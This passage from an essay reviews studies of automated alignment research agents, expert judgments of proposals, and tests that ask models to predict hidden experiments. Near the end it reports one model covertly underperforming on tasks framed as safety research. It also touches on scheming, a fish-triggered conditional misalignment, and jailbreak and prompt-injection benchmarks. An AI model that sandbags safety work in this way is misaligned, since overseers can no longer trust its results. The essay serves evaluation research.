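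These were also single runs, and forbidding a technique restricts an agent more than hiding a paper about it, because the agent may already know the technique. But evaluators could use this design to value sources without relying on citations or a model's opinion. They could identify the technique each source contributes, forbid it, and measure how much worse the final result becomes.

### Convergence on one line of work

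For each failure, the AARs' methods were very similar to one another. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods had the model generate answers that didn't give in to the user and then trained it on them, building on a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and others. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this similarity to the dominant literature on each failure.

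That explanation fits the preferences that models share when they choose from a fixed list of papers, but the experiment can't confirm it. All five AARs are copies of one model, so they probably remember the same methods from training. They also see the same leaderboard and can copy the leader's code. To separate these causes, an experimenter could give each AAR a survey of a different part of the literature and hide the leaderboard.

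In one of the study's experiments, different starting points alone didn't prevent convergence. Chen and colleagues gave some teams working on jailbreaks five different human ideas, one for each AAR, and gave other teams a single shared idea. They sorted the resulting methods into eight families and measured diversity by entropy, which is 0 bits if all recent methods belong to one family and 3 bits if all eight are equally common. The teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and those with one at 1.5, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, the entropy of a 92% to 8% split between two families.

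Convergence doesn't seem to have held the AARs back. Over the ten main runs, the diversity of methods stayed at about half of its maximum and drifted slightly down, while scores kept rising. This is weak evidence because the score is the best result so far, so it can't fall. Comparing runs is more informative, and over seven runs of each kind, the jailbreak teams with five ideas did no better than the teams with one idea or none.

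In another experiment, the AARs could train a model only with methods that an AI judge found surprising enough. The trained models scored at least as well as before on benchmarks for sycophancy and power seeking. But when an AI auditor tested the models in scenarios it had invented, the one trained with the more novel method was much safer on power seeking and less safe on sycophancy.

All these results concern the range of methods that the AARs tried, not the range of papers that they or the librarians read. A team can read widely and still settle on one method. Settling on one method is also sensible when a benchmark shows that it works, and on two failures the AARs did switch to a different kind of training once it scored better. An agent that settles on a method without such feedback has less reason to think it has chosen the right one.

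### Runs that started from researchers' ideas

Chen and colleagues also tested whether AARs do better when they start from a human idea. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and published on at least one of the ten failures. The AARs did about as well in 30 runs that began with one of these ideas as in 30 runs without one.

These runs don't show whether the researchers' choice of sources has value, because both sets began with the same literature survey. The AARs never had to rely on what a researcher had read, which reached them only through a single proposal and its references. If the survey already covered the important papers, even an excellent choice of sources would have made no difference. The researchers could also use AI assistants to search for papers, so their references weren't purely a human selection. Testing human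 source selection would require replacing the librarians' survey with one that researchers had compiled.

The study includes one human proposal and one AAR proposal in full, both for deception. Both methods train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives to a plain question, but their lists of related work share only two papers out of 14. The human researcher cited an experiment in which a similar method had worked on the model they were trying to fix, and a paper on how preference optimisation can backfire. The AAR cited neither, but its method scored higher.

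This is only one pair, and a list of related work may leave out much of what its author read. Still, two quite different lists supported nearly the same idea, which is a reason not to judge an agent's reading by its overlap with an expert's references. The 1,601 short papers that the AARs wrote would allow a larger test. Each has references and most have a score, so an evaluator could check whether methods whose papers cited certain sources scored higher than other methods from the same stage of the same run.

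### Judging proposals without a benchmark

Much alignment research has no leaderboard on which a poor choice would show, so evaluators have to rely on expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI-safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers, four per question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

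Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after the discussion. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the test partly measures agreement with that person.

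Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models, at 60%. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test shows a gap between models and researchers but can't reliably rank the models.

Some of the models' mistakes resemble a common mistake in choosing sources, which is to prefer papers that match the wording of a brief over papers that would help the project. The instructions said not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question. Yet this was the main reason in 42% of the models' explanations when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, compared with 5% for other pairs. Fable 5 got 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions right, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those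 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, but 18 pairs are too few to measure this habit precisely.

The researchers' discussions in *TASTE* give some idea of how much knowledge of the literature affects such judgments, although the paper doesn't test what a model reads. In 9% of disagreements, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. Disagreements more often arose because researchers had different expectations about what would work (23%), weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently (21%) or had misread the proposal (17%). On these figures, two well-read researchers would still disagree often, which supports treating taste as more than reading. But the 9% probably understates how much reading matters, because two researchers who had both missed the same paper wouldn't have disagreed about it, and researchers' expectations about what works must come partly from what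 they have read.

The proposals from Baig and colleagues could also be used for a cheap experiment. Opus 4.6 wrote three-quarters of the first drafts with summaries of relevant papers in its prompt and the rest without them. If experts scored a random sample of each kind without knowing which was which, their scores would show whether the summaries led to better proposals.

### Predicting the experiments missing from a paper

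Another way to test judgment without a benchmark is to hide part of a published paper. For *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?*, a study on LessWrong, researchers took four recent alignment papers and removed everything except the main finding. They asked seven models to propose up to 64 follow-up experiments for each paper, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged which proposals matched the hidden ones. The table shows the results with 64 proposals, averaged over four attempts for the best model:

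| Paper | Hidden experiments | Found by the best model | Found by any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Spec Midtraining* | 8 | 6.5 | 8 |
| *Prefill Awareness* | 12 | 8.8 | 10 |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 9 | 5.0 | 7 |
| *Conditional Misalignment* | 7 | 2.0 | 2 |

Results depended more on the paper than on the model. *Conditional Misalignment* was by far the hardest. Its main finding is that models trained on a mix of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes behave well on ordinary questions but badly when a prompt mentions fish or the sea. In a technique called inoculation prompting, developers train a model on bad behaviour while explicitly asking for it, so that the model doesn't behave that way without the request. Five of the hidden experiments apply the paper's finding to this technique, a connection that none of the tested models made.

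The models had only the shortened paper to work from, so this result shows what they thought of unaided. It doesn't show whether they would have looked in the right literature if they could search, which is what matters most on an open brief. The instructions also told them to base their proposals on the paper's own models, datasets and methods, which discouraged them from borrowing techniques from elsewhere. Some of their other ideas were reasonable. One was to test whether the bad behaviour fades as prompts move further in meaning from fish, but it earned no credit because the authors hadn't pursued it.

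A follow-up test suggests that finding the right literature wouldn't have been enough. The researchers showed three models one of the experiments on inoculation prompting and asked them to propose the rest. The models proposed the most similar remaining experiment in about a quarter of 35 attempts, and never proposed the two most in-depth ones. Knowing the relevant technique helped a little, but the models still had to work out what to test.

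The study also shows how hard it is to check whether a model remembers a paper. The researchers asked each model if it recognised the shortened text, and they left two models out of the figures for *Alignment Pretraining* because they said they did. A reader pointed out that one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, came out two months before the paper. The researchers accepted the correction, and both they and the reader doubt that memory affected the results. A model's own report is therefore a poor check for contamination in tests such as INSPIRE. The reader suggested giving a model only the title and authors and asking for details of the paper. Giving the same test to a model that predates the paper can show how many details guesswork alone would get right.

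### Research that is hard to check

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the most important parts of alignment research are also the hardest to check. They focus on tasks with no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding which research directions deserve resources or combining many studies to estimate whether a new model is safe to release.

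The second task depends on which papers an agent selects. Suppose a team starts with even odds that a new model is scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own), and each of ten papers halves those odds. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. If they all rest on one assumption and so amount to a single piece of evidence, the risk is still 33%. With so many papers, the team may not notice the assumption.

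The team could have an agent pick a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine. Bowkis and colleagues object that the team would then have to trust the agent's judgment of which papers are important. In the example, three independent papers would lower the risk to 11%. If the agent picked three that share the assumption, the team would still calculate 11%, although the right figure is 33%. Each paper could be relevant, credible and correct, so scoring them one at a time wouldn't reveal the mistake.

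Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to spot in AI research than in human research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice but leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model also share blind spots, so a second agent may not catch what the first overlooked.

Some researchers hope that training on tasks with checkable answers will also improve judgment on tasks without them. Ding and colleagues' training on successful searches would be an example if it also helped with briefs that have no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anyone could confirm such an improvement directly, because measuring it requires a way to score the tasks without checkable answers. One answer, for which they cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is to understand generalisation well enough to predict the improvement without measuring it. Another is to practise on finished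 projects whose outcome came after the model's training ended, as INSPIRE tries to do.

They also propose a test that could measure selection without asking an expert which papers matter. One agent would condense a large body of research into a few new documents, and a second would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from those documents alone. An evaluator could score a short reading list the same way. A list that left out a major line of evidence would score low, but the score wouldn't reveal an assumption that the whole literature shares.

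Chen and colleagues are more optimistic about what benchmarks can do. They argue that many alignment failures are already measurable, that slow human experiments hold back progress on them, and that automation is safer when benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a method works. Their results support this for the ten failures they studied, since the winning methods also worked on unseen benchmarks and larger models. They accept that the results may not extend to research that is hard to check.

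Benchmarks also make it less important to choose papers well. An AAR that follows a misleading paper loses about half an hour before it can try something else, so it can recover from many poor choices in a run of 150 methods. The same mistake goes uncorrected for much longer when an experiment takes weeks or no score shows that it failed. So even a precise estimate of the survey's value on sycophancy would be weak evidence of its value on harder problems.

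Someone still has to choose the benchmarks, which is itself a choice of sources. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom there. On two others, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on the second. In the main runs, people had chosen several benchmarks for each failure after inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark. The AARs therefore succeeded partly because people had selected the datasets carefully, which an assistant with an open brief would have to do for itself.

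An assistant can also score low on a safety brief for reasons other than poor judgment. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. An evaluator should therefore repeat a search test with the same problem in a neutral setting before attributing a poor result to inability.
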